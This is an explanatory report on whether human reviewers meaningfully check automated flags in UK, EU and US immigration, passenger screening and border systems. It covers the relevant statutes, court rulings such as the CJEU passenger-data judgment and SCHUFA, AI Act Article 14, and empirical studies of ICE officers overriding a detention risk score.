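The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful, but anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can also make regulations declaring that certain kinds of decision do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore declare a light check sufficient, subject to Parliament's approval.

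If a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and no human was meaningfully involved in it, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The Act generally permits fully automated decisions with these safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The EU rule, by contrast, starts from a prohibition.

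The safeguards do not apply when an officer's role in a decision is meaningful, so the Home Office has an incentive to describe it that way. Mariam could lose her right to demand a proper human review because an official has already clicked "accept".

ICO guidance on AI, written before the Act, requires reviewers to weigh the recommendation instead of applying it routinely, take other information into account, and have the authority and competence to go against it. IPIC's users seem to have that authority. It is harder to tell whether they weigh each recommendation. The best evidence would be how often they reject one and how long they keep a file open before accepting one.

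The Home Office's case is weak on profiling. The Commissioner accepted its statement that IPIC uses none, but the requester wrote to the Commissioner as though the Home Office itself considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people. UK law defines profiling as using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or movements. A rule that checks whether a passport has expired hardly does that, but a rule that estimates whether someone is likely to abscond clearly does, even if an official wrote it by hand. A tool that was not trained can therefore still profile people, and whether IPIC does depends on rules that the Home Office has withheld.

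The Data Protection Act 2018 also has an immigration exemption, which lets the Home Office refuse to give people information about their data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice effective immigration control. Courts have twice found the exemption unlawful as drafted, and the government has added safeguards, including a requirement to decide case by case. People can still contest an automated decision under the exemption, but they will struggle to do so if they can't find out what the software recommended. Separate rules for criminal law enforcement let authorities withhold the safeguards for automated decisions in some circumstances if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision soon afterwards.

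### The public register

The UK government publishes records of algorithmic tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must complete a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Each record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified. The standard dates from 2021, too late to cover the streaming tool.

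A complete record for IPIC would answer several of the questions above, such as which actions it recommends and what officers see on screen. But departments can leave out information that they could withhold under freedom of information law, and the ICO has already let the Home Office withhold details of how IPIC selects and ranks cases. The Home Office argued that migrants could use those details to make their cases look low priority. The requester replied that migrants would also need to know how much weight each factor carried and be able to change the facts about themselves. His point is strong for age or nationality, which a migrant can't change to suit a rule, but weaker for something like a missing travel document. The Commissioner found that disclosure "would be likely" to cause harm, which was enough to justify withholding the details.

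The dispute took almost 13 months from the first request to the decision, and the Home Office released more of its documents only after the Commissioner formally demanded information. Those documents concern how IPIC should work. The register's questions are also mainly about design, so even a complete record might not show how many recommendations officers rejected last year, or whether they rejected more for some nationalities than for others.

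## European Union rules on checking flagged travellers

European Union law is more specific than British or American law about what an official must do with an automated flag. The rules vary by system, and the best-tested are those on airline passenger data, which the EU's highest court examined closely in 2022.

### Passenger data

For each booking, an airline creates a passenger name record (PNR) that includes the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage information. The European Union's PNR Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/681*, requires airlines to send the records for all flights between the EU and other countries to a national office called a passenger information unit. The unit may use them only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

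Its software searches police databases for each passenger and tests the booking against "pre-determined criteria", which describe how offenders tend to travel. In its review of the Directive, the European Commission (2020) listed some criteria that national authorities had reported, including a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

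The data arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. A person at the unit must review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Those authorities may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone.

### Five wrong matches out of six

The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of these rules, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the Directive but read strict conditions into it. It cited the Commission's review, which reported that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers found the software's match was wrong for at least five out of six people it had identified.

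So if the software flagged 600 passengers, reviewers cleared at least 500 and passed on no more than 100. Precision was at most about 17 percent, and possibly lower, because the police still had to find out whether the rest had done anything. One reason for the errors, according to the Court, is that nobody verifies the passenger data before the software analyses them. The figure combines database matches with matches against the criteria, so it doesn't show which kind was wrong more often.

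The high rejection rate is some evidence that the reviewers were actually checking the matches. The European units rejected most of their software's matches, whereas the State Department seems to have cleared none of the foreign students whose names ICE sent it in 2025. But the rate doesn't show that the units rejected the right matches. A reviewer can reject a match in seconds if the name is right but the birth date is wrong. The same reviewer might forward every doubtful match against the criteria without changing the overall rate much.

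According to the legal journal eucrim, the Commission argued that the system found high-risk travellers without impinging on honest ones, since the authorities received only a small fraction of passengers' data. This argument leaves out the flagged travellers whom reviewers cleared. Most of them will never know that an official studied their bookings, which can reveal whom they travel with, how they pay and sometimes their health or diet.

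The CJEU accepted that the software's wrong matches and missed offenders make the system less suitable for its purpose. It did not find the system unsuitable, because the software had already helped to identify dangerous passengers, but it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the manual review working properly.

That reasoning relies heavily on the reviewers. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) criticises the Court for accepting error-prone flagging because a manual review follows it. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the Court never said how many wrong matches would be too many. If five wrong matches out of six are acceptable, it is hard to say why 99 out of 100 would not be, as long as somebody checks them. More wrong matches also leave less time for each check, so the review is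 likely to get worse as the system depends on it more. However, the Court also required the units to revise their criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce wrong matches. A unit that kept a bad rule for years and relied on its staff to correct the results would be breaking that requirement.

### What the Court required of reviewers

The CJEU filled in much of what the Directive's short clause on manual review left out. Each unit must give its staff clear and objective criteria for judging a match. Staff may pass a match on only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must document the review so that someone can later check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

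These rules would have changed some of the American cases. The DHS analysts who reported on Rümeysa Öztürk had no definition of support for terrorism. A European reviewer of her file would have had to decide whether a newspaper article and an indirect link to a student group created a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist offence, and the file would have gone no further if they did not. The duty to keep records also addresses the poor notes American auditors found in some visa screening files.

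Reviewers must also reject discriminatory results. The Directive bans criteria based on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and similar characteristics, and the Court extended the ban to neutral-sounding rules that put one of these groups at a particular disadvantage. National authorities had told the European Commission that their systems block sensitive data, so nobody could base criteria on it. Under the Court's interpretation, blocking the data is not enough. Suppose a unit flags cash bookings from three travel agencies whose customers mostly belong to one immigrant community. That rule could be unlawful even though it never mentions ethnicity.

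A reviewer looking at one booking can hardly see this problem, because it shows only in the totals. The ban on processing sensitive data makes those totals harder to produce, since the unit does not know its passengers' ethnicity or religion. The unit could compare nationalities, which it does know, or study a rule's effects on a sample of volunteers, but neither method would catch everything.

The criteria must take account of facts in the traveller's favour as well as facts against. For example, if an expensive detour counts as suspicious, a four-day stay at the stopover should count in the passenger's favour, because it is consistent with tourism. This could remove many wrong matches before they reach a reviewer.

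The CJEU also ruled that a person affected by a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to challenge the decision in court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The British Home Office, by contrast, has withheld the details of how its enforcement tool selects cases.

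Travellers can use these rights only if they know there was a match. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal commentary, says the judgment appears to create a duty to notify people, and Verfassungsblog reaches a similar conclusion for matches that a reviewer has confirmed. It points out that neither the Directive nor most national laws expressly contain such a duty. A passenger whom the police question at the gate may therefore never learn that a booking pattern was the reason.

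### The limit on self-learning software

The CJEU ruled out machine learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. It based this on the word "pre-determined", since a criterion is not determined in advance if the software can change it later. The court was also concerned that if a reviewer cannot find out why the program matched a passenger, the individual review may become pointless, and the passenger cannot show a court that the result was discriminatory.

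The ban's reach is less clear, and a contribution to the same debate on Verfassungsblog (2023) discusses it. A European unit could probably use a decision tree like the one in Canada's visitor visa triage, because the tree does not change by itself and staff can trace each result. A large neural network that officials had approved and frozen is a harder case, because it would not modify its criteria but a reviewer might still be unable to say why it had picked out a passenger. Such a network should also be barred under the Court's reasoning about opacity, although the wording of the ban doesn't clearly cover it. Newer models can write a plausible explanation for any match, but a reviewer would still need a way to check that it gave the real cause.

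### An application through ETIAS

Passenger data rules concern suspected criminals. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will check ordinary visitors, namely citizens of 59 countries and territories who can enter 30 European countries without a visa. Mariam would still have to apply for a visa, but her cousin Karim, a Canadian citizen, would need an ETIAS authorisation for a holiday in Rome.

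Karim doesn't need an ETIAS travel authorisation yet. The system was still not operating on 23 November 2026, according to El Cronista's *España pedirá el permiso ETIAS a viajeros de 59 países y territorios* (2026). The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of the year, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported a delay with no new date. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since told the member states in a letter that it will launch in 2027, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* reports that the Polish government expects the launch between April and June. For the first six months, travellers without an authorisation can still enter if they meet the other conditions. On the Polish timetable, Karim could therefore travel without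 one until at least October 2027.

When the system starts, Karim will fill in an online form with his passport details, home address, education and occupation. He will also answer questions about criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country. Under the ETIAS Regulation of 2018, software then compares the form with EU databases of entry bans, lost passports, visas and border crossings, with Europol and Interpol data, and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime. If the software finds nothing, it issues the authorisation without an official seeing the application. When the Commission proposed the system, it expected this to happen in about 95 percent of cases. That would leave about 50,000 hits, the ETIAS term for automated flags, per million applications.

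| Stage | Who acts | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated comparison | Software | Issues the authorisation if there is no hit | Usually minutes |
| Verification | ETIAS Central Unit, at the EU border agency Frontex | Checks whether the hit really concerns the applicant | 12 hours |
| Manual processing | ETIAS National Unit of one country | Assesses the risk, then issues or refuses | 96 hours from the application |
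| Further documents | Applicant, then the National Unit | Applicant replies, then the unit decides | 10 days to reply, then 96 hours |
| Interview | Applicant and the National Unit | The unit questions the applicant, then decides | Up to about 30 days in all |

The Central Unit's job resembles that of the American analysts who check watchlist matches. If the entry ban belongs to another man called Karim Haddad, the unit removes the hit and the software issues the authorisation. If the ban is his, or the unit is unsure, the case goes to a National Unit, normally in the country whose record caused the hit. Officials there can look up the reason for the ban, which might be difficult for officials elsewhere, but they may be reluctant to admit that their own entry was a mistake.

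The National Unit has almost no discretion over some hits. If Karim is subject to an entry ban in the Schengen Information System, the EU's shared database of police and border alerts, the unit must refuse him. The human check then amounts to confirming his identity. If the ban is unjustified, he has to challenge it separately, because the ETIAS reviewer cannot ignore it.

EU law is more generous to the families of EU citizens than to other travellers. Spain turned away two Algerian men married to Spanish women because another country had entered alerts against them. In *Commission v Spain* (2006), the Court of Justice held that Spain should first have checked whether the men posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. Biltgen (2024), one of the judges in the passenger data case, cited this ruling in a speech on automated decision-making. A traveller without a family member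 who is an EU citizen cannot rely on it in the same way.

### Hits from screening rules

Karim can also produce a hit without appearing in any database. ETIAS will apply screening rules, which the Regulation describes as profiling. These rules compare a traveller's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation with combinations that the Central Unit associates with overstaying, security threats or epidemic disease. The Central Unit derives these risk indicators partly from statistics on overstays and refusals at the border. The indicators must not be based on sex or age alone, and they may not use race, religion, political opinion or similar characteristics.

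If officials define the indicators by hand, the screening uses written rules rather than a learned model. It could still develop the same feedback loop as the British streaming tool, because past refusals at the border help shape the indicators.

The Regulation forbids the National Unit from deciding automatically on the basis of such a hit. An official must assess each applicant's risk individually and record the reasons for approving or refusing the application. By contrast, staff using the British enforcement tool reportedly have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

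The official's assessment could still add no new information. Suppose a rule flags unemployed men in their twenties from a certain city, and Karim is one. The official opens Karim's form and reads the same answers the rule used, so nothing on it can contradict the rule. To learn anything new, the official has to ask for a return ticket, a bank statement or an explanation of how Karim will pay for the trip.

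Once Karim sends the documents, the official gets another 96 hours to decide, so asking for evidence does not reduce the time available. But it creates more work, and a busy official might prefer to decide from the form alone.

If the responsible unit consults a second member state and that state gives a reasoned negative opinion, the unit must refuse a normal authorisation, even if its own official would have approved it. The consulted state has 60 hours to reply, and a failure to reply counts as approval. Because the objecting state must give its reasons, this is better than what happened to Badar Khan Suri, where American agencies deferred to each other and nobody confirmed the accusation. But the official who signs the refusal may still not be the person who judged the evidence.

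A refusal must tell Karim which legal ground applies, which country refused him and how to appeal. The ground may be only "security risk", which is hard to answer. For ordinary visas, the Court of Justice held in 2020 that a refusal based on another member state's objection must name that state and give the essence of its reasons. The court has applied that ruling by analogy to passenger data, so it would probably take a similar view of ETIAS.

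Karim can appeal in the country that refused him, under its national law. He can also see his application file, subject to data protection rules. This is far more than a refused applicant at a US consulate normally gets. But he may need a lawyer in a foreign country, and his holiday will probably be over before a court hears the case. He can also apply again, and the earlier refusal must not automatically lead to another.

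### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 seems not to apply to most of the systems above, because they leave the formal refusal to a person.

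The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21) weakened this defence. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The agency gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only provided information and its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the refusal counted as a decision, a gap in the law would leave the applicant unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA could say that it had not refused the loan, and the lender could say that an employee had made the decision and that it did not know how the score worked.

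A similar test applies to a border flag, and all three conditions must be met: software produced the flag by processing personal data, the result seriously affects the traveller, and the officer draws strongly on the flag. The first condition is usually easy to assess. A visa refusal surely meets the second, and two extra questions at passport control surely don't. A delay that makes a traveller miss her brother's graduation might or might not.

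The officer's reliance on the flag is the hardest to prove. In *SCHUFA* the near-automatic refusals were enough, but a refusal rate can be high even when officers don't rely on the flag. In a hypothetical example with three kinds of flag, officers decide 100 flagged files of each kind, and then other officers decide the same files without seeing the flag.

| Invented example: 100 files per flag | Refused with the flag visible | Refused with the flag hidden |
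|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 95 | 93 |
| High risk rating | 95 | 30 |
| Weak name match | 15 | 14 |

Officers refuse 95 applicants in each of the top two rows. They would have noticed nearly all the missing documents anyway, so that flag only saves time. The risk rating, however, accounts for 65 of the 95 refusals, so calling it mere advice would be misleading. The weak name match changes almost nothing. The Court of Justice did not require this kind of experiment, but an agency could run one cheaply to show that its officers exercise independent judgment.

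Passenger data look most like the bottom row, because reviewers who reject at least five matches out of six are not, overall, drawing strongly on the software's result. An ETIAS hit on an entry ban is at the other end, because the unit must refuse the traveller once it has confirmed their identity. But an official decided to impose the ban, and the software only found it. The screening rules come closest to *SCHUFA*, since software produces the profile and a person acts on it. Whether they meet the test will depend on how often the National Units refuse applicants whom only a rule has flagged.

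The comparison calls for caution because SCHUFA was a private company selling scores to separate lenders, and that separation created the gap. A visa department that runs its own software is responsible for both the flag and the refusal, so a court may see less need to treat the flag as a decision. For police work, Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) applies instead of Article 22 and covers similar ground. Proving that a flag was the real decision might not stop the system, because Article 22 allows EU or national law to authorise automated decisions if that law also protects people's rights and interests. The applicant might still gain an explanation and a proper human review.

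### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them. In migration, these include systems that assess the risk a traveller poses and those that help officials examine visa or asylum applications. A system that only does preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk class, but not if it profiles people.

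The Act does not cover every automated flag. It defines AI as software that infers from its input how to produce an output, and the definition is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A plain watchlist match is therefore probably outside the Act. The ETIAS screening rules may be too, as may any European equivalent of the Home Office's "business rules". The result is odd because the traveller suffers the same delay whether a person wrote the rule or software inferred it.

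For a high-risk system, the developer must make it possible for the people overseeing it to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The agency that uses the system must then give the job to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need.

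If an official receives a learned model's "high risk" label for Mariam, then under Article 14 the official should know, for example, that the model performs badly on applicants with short travel histories, and should be able to see enough to interpret the label. The official must also be able to approve her anyway. A system that showed only the label, or that sent every approval of an applicant labelled high risk to a manager who always reversed it, would not meet the Article's purpose, even though a person entered each decision.

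Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and searches a database for it. The agency may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover passport gates that compare a traveller's face with the passport photograph, because they only confirm a claimed identity.

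How much the second reviewer helps depends on why the first one makes mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 percent of false matches for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness, only 1 percent get past both. If they make mistakes because two men look alike in a blurred picture, the second reviewer will probably make the same mistake as the first, and close to 10 percent will get through. The requirement to check "separately" is important because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer is even more likely to repeat the mistake.

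Migration, border control, asylum and law enforcement uses are exempt from the two-person check only if an EU or national law considers the check disproportionate for that use. One argument for an exemption is that having a second person verify every face match at a busy airport could lengthen already long queues. But a traveller at the border may face detention or removal within hours, which is when a wrong match does the most damage. A narrower law could let one official hold a traveller briefly but require a second to confirm the match before anyone detains or removes them. The rest of Article 14 applies with or without the exemption.

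### Later dates for border systems

None of these rules bind border agencies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards that developers need were not ready.

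The EU's own large databases have even longer to comply. The 2024 Act lists them, including the Schengen Information System, the visa database, the biometric Entry/Exit System and ETIAS. AI components that go into service in these systems before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030. If ETIAS opens between April and June 2027, any AI in it at that point would fall under the 2030 deadline, while a national visa tool that went into service in 2028 would have to comply at once.

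The extra time makes some sense because the databases are connected and every country that uses them would have to adapt. But they hold data on most foreigners who enter the EU, so the systems that affect the most travellers would be among the last to meet the standard. Meanwhile, the ETIAS Regulation's duty to review hits will apply when the system launches, and the passenger data rules already apply.

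### A person in the process

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a person's presence alone is not enough. Most of the Article, however, is about what overseers are able to do. A developer could supply an override button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and an agency could appoint qualified staff, yet each official might still have only 20 seconds per case and never use the button. The Article sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to measure how often overseers disagree with the system or whether they are right when they do.

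Testing a random sample of decisions would show whether 20 seconds was enough for the task, without imposing a fixed minimum time or a quota of overrides. A defender of the rules could object that a fixed minimum would be arbitrary, since 20 seconds may be plenty for comparing two birth dates but too short for judging a travel pattern. They could also fairly object to a quota, because officials would reject good matches to fill it.

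The EU's passenger data rules require staff to review matches manually, and by 2020 every member state had put this duty into its law, according to the European Commission. As evidence of practice, the Commission described IT systems and internal procedures that force staff to verify each match. These show that a person is involved, but not that the review is effective. The share of matches that staff reject is somewhat more informative because it records their decisions. Only a blind second review of some matches would show whether those decisions were right.

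The Commission also found that four member states had not correctly transposed the ban on discriminatory criteria into national law. A reviewer in those countries could follow national law and still approve a match that EU law forbids.

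## Whether human reviewers catch wrong flags

The Court of Justice upheld Europe's passenger screening on the assumption that reviewers can tell a wrong match from a right one. Britain, Canada and the United States make the same assumption when they assure applicants that a person checks the software's results. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments and by studying records of officials' decisions. The records closest to visa and border decisions come from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers received computer-generated risk scores for people in custody and could overrule them.

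### Three kinds of mistake

People who worry about automation bias usually focus on reviewers following wrong flags. Reviewers can also reject correct flags, and as a group they can reject flags more readily for some people than for others.

If reviewers catch wrong flags more often for one group than for another, they can do harm even when review improves the results for everybody. Suppose software wrongly flags Canadians and Nigerians at the same rate, 100 from each group out of equal numbers of applicants, and reviewers clear 80 of the Canadians and 40 of the Nigerians. Both groups are better off than they would have been without review, but 60 Nigerians are still wrongly flagged, compared with 20 Canadians.

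The overturn rate cannot separate these mistakes from good work. In another invented example, two reviewers each receive 100 flags, half of them wrong.

| Invented example: 100 flags, 50 of them wrong | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags set aside | 45 | 25 |
| Right flags set aside | 5 | 25 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% |

Telling these two reviewers apart requires knowing which flags were right. This is often impossible in visa work, because no one can observe whether a refused applicant would have overstayed.

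### The detention risk score

In 2012 DHS adopted the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that helped ICE decide whether to detain or release people in its custody. The department wanted the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or were dangerous, according to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022). *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) reports that the Obama administration expected its own officers to resist a more lenient policy and hoped that a consistent score would nudge them towards it.

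The tool added up points under written rules to rate each person as a low, medium or high risk to public safety and to give a similar rating for flight risk. In early versions, for example, a minor traffic offence in the previous five years added two points to the safety score. The tool then recommended detention, release or bond, or left the decision to a supervisor. Officers and their supervisors decided whether to affirm or override the recommendation, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). Anyone who disagreed with the recommendation had to enter an explanation.

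Koulish and Calvo analysed the records of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, which ICE released under the Freedom of Information Act. ICE used 19 versions of the tool in that time. The researchers focused on the versions in use before and after the 2012 election and in the run-up to the 2016 election.

| How often officers dissented | Version 2.3 (2012 election) | Version 6.3 (2016 election) |
|---|---|---|
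| People rated a low safety risk | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| People rated a high safety risk | 17.8% | 1.7% |

Under the earlier version of ICE's tool, officers objected almost twice as often when it had rated someone low as when it had rated someone high. Under the later version, they objected almost 12 times as often. The software was often more lenient than the officers, although legislators who require human review tend to imagine a person softening a machine's harsh decisions.

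A dissent rate measures disagreement and doesn't show who was right. If the tool underestimated danger more often than it exaggerated it, the officers had good reason to object mainly to low ratings. Koulish and Calvo tried to allow for this with a standard method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups into two parts:

dissent(low) − dissent(high) = [*x*(low) − *x*(high)] × *b*(high) + *x*(low) × [*b*(low) − *b*(high)]

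Here *x* stands for the recorded features of a case, such as the flight-risk rating and the workload of the office, and *b* for how strongly each feature is associated with dissent. The first part of the sum is the gap that would arise from differences in those features between low-rated and high-rated cases. The second part arises because officers react differently to the same features when the rating changes. This second part accounted for 4.7 of the 14.9 percentage points under the earlier version and 9.9 of the 18.6 points under the later one.

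Koulish and Calvo call this second part "punitive bias". Their method cannot show that all of it is bias, because it also includes the effect of anything the officer saw in the file that the dataset left out, such as the details of an old conviction.

The timing of the dissents is harder to explain by what was in the files. While version 6.3 was in use, the overall rate of dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, although the rules for scoring people had not changed. Officers also dissented more on Thursdays and less on Fridays.

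On Monday 26 September 2016, the union that represents ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the surrounding six weeks, officers dissented in 26 percent of the cases that the tool had rated as a low safety risk. That rate rose to 43.5 percent on Tuesday and 53.1 percent on Wednesday. The people in custody are unlikely to have become so much more dangerous in two days. But the tool rated only about 115 people a day as low risk, so the daily rates are based on small numbers. The paper's regression for the same weeks also gives a dissent rate of just 7.4 percent for low-risk cases, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The endorsement plausibly increased dissent, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

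### How ICE edited the score to match its officers

Officers' dissent from the tool fell sharply between 2012 and 2016, while ICE was changing the tool to match officers' decisions. Some of the fall probably came from officers getting used to the tool, since dissent halved within a year under version 2.3 while the rules stayed the same. The falling rate alone therefore doesn't show that officers had come to trust the tool or that its ratings had become more accurate.

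In January 2014, ICE headquarters told its field offices that it was bringing the score closer to the decisions officers were making. It wanted to reduce how often supervisors had to override the tool. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people were rated a low safety risk.

ICE rewrote the tool's rules again in February 2015, after President Obama announced new enforcement priorities. It removed most of the factors that had measured flight risk, including a person's ties to home and community, and replaced them with facts such as how recently the person had entered the country. The tool still produced a "flight risk" rating, but the rating no longer measured the same thing. Koulish and Calvo object that someone can be a priority for deportation without being likely to flee.

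One of the 2015 edits made the tool more lenient. Until then, two traffic offences in five years were enough for a medium safety rating. That rule affected many people who had only driven without a licence in states that would not issue one to immigrants without proof of legal status. ICE moved such offences into a new category that did not count as evidence of danger.

Overall, though, the edits favoured detention. In *The Human Factor*, the published version of their study, Koulish and Calvo (2021) found that larger gaps between how often officers dissented from low ratings and from high ones led to more punitive scoring in later versions. ICE seems to have treated its officers' disagreement as proof that the tool was wrong. An override can reveal a real fault, but to check whether these did, ICE would have needed to know how many of the people it rated low-risk and released went on to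 miss a hearing or commit a crime.

### The change of June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. It had already stopped recommending bond, so it could now only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut the rate of these referrals by two-thirds, and the tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

This created a good test of whether officers were judging cases for themselves, because people who came into custody in early June were probably much like those who had come in during late May. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after the change and finds that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. That is about 50 more people detained for every 1,000 decisions. If officers had been deciding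 on the facts, the missing recommendation should have made little difference.

The tool began recommending detention for many people it would previously have released or referred, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's recommendation.

Hausman's figures also make it clearer whether officers in the earlier dissents wanted detention or release. Koulish and Calvo inferred that officers who objected in low-risk cases wanted detention, but some of the people in those cases were rated a high flight risk, so the officer might have been arguing for release. Hausman grouped overrides by the tool's recommendation. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain.

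The same officers ignored the tool when it was lenient and followed it when it was strict. Automation bias alone can't explain this, because it would have led them to follow the tool in both cases. They may have believed most of these people belonged in detention. They may also have read the new settings as an instruction from management, which the settings in effect were. ICE officers answer to supervisors, and Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why they so rarely overrode a recommendation to detain.

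Judges deciding on bail have that independence, and they behave differently. In one set of criminal cases that Hausman cites, they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. He knew of no court where judges had accepted nearly every recommendation to detain.

Hausman could not tell how much of the effect came from removing the recommendation, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. The data also don't include nationality or race, so they can't show whether officers overrode the tool more often for some groups. Both ICE studies cover decisions made no later than 2017, under instructions that may have changed since.

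### Evidence from other settings

Research on criminal courts has found evidence that judges override risk scores unevenly. Judges often set a high bond despite a low score, and according to Hausman's summary of that research, they do this particularly when the defendant is Black.

Two experiments on teacher evaluation tested for automation bias. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias.

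The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Researchers call this tendency to accept advice when it fits a stereotype selective adherence. Whether the advice came from software or a person made no significant difference. If visa officers behave the same way, replacing the software with a human adviser would not help. But judging a teacher on paper differs greatly from deciding a real visa application, and officials whose agency has recently been held accountable for discrimination may be more careful.

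Interviews are more reassuring. In Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, frontline officials most often said they combined algorithmic tools with their own judgement. Ignoring the tools was the second most common response, and deferring to them was rare. This partly fits the ICE data, since officers there did not accept everything the tool produced. But people seldom describe themselves as rubber stamps, and officers who say they use their own judgement could be correcting the software's mistakes or overriding it out of prejudice.

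The broadest evidence comes from a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI systems worked together. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports the review's main finding that, on average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse on decision tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something.

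If a reviewer alone is right 80 percent of the time, the software alone 90 percent and the two together 87 percent, the combination is more accurate than the reviewer but less accurate than the software. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the agency would do otherwise.

The review also found that combining people with AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. Wilson and colleagues conclude that better models could lead to worse results. The finding is still encouraging for many visa and border flags, because a name match based on a few fields is much weaker evidence than the full file, and a person who reads the file ought to improve on it. Review is harder to defend where the software is more accurate than the reviewer, and an agency that has never measured the accuracy of either can't know which is more accurate.

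### Blame, rarity and time

An ICE officer may face an investigation and bad press after releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but few people outside the detainee's family will hear about a needless detention. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers therefore treat a mistaken release as the worse mistake.

A visa officer faces a similar imbalance. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *M* the blame she would receive for clearing a right flag, and *W* the blame for upholding a wrong one. Upholding the flag is the safer choice for her if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or:

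*p* > *W* / (*M* + *W*)

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for a wrongful refusal and a missed case, she upholds flags that are more likely right than wrong. If a missed case would bring 19 times as much blame, she upholds any flag with more than a 5 percent chance of being right. In the hypothetical visa program where only 0.9 percent of flags are right, upholding every flag unread would be safer for her if a missed case would bring more than about 111 times the blame of a wrongful refusal. A ratio that high is quite plausible for terrorism.

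Reading the file can still protect an applicant, because it changes *p*, the chance that the flag is right. If the person on the watchlist is 60 and the applicant is nine, *p* falls to almost zero, and even a very cautious officer will clear the flag. This may help explain why European passenger data units rejected at least five out of six matches. A flag based on a vague pattern is more dangerous for the applicant, because nothing in the file can bring *p* close to zero.

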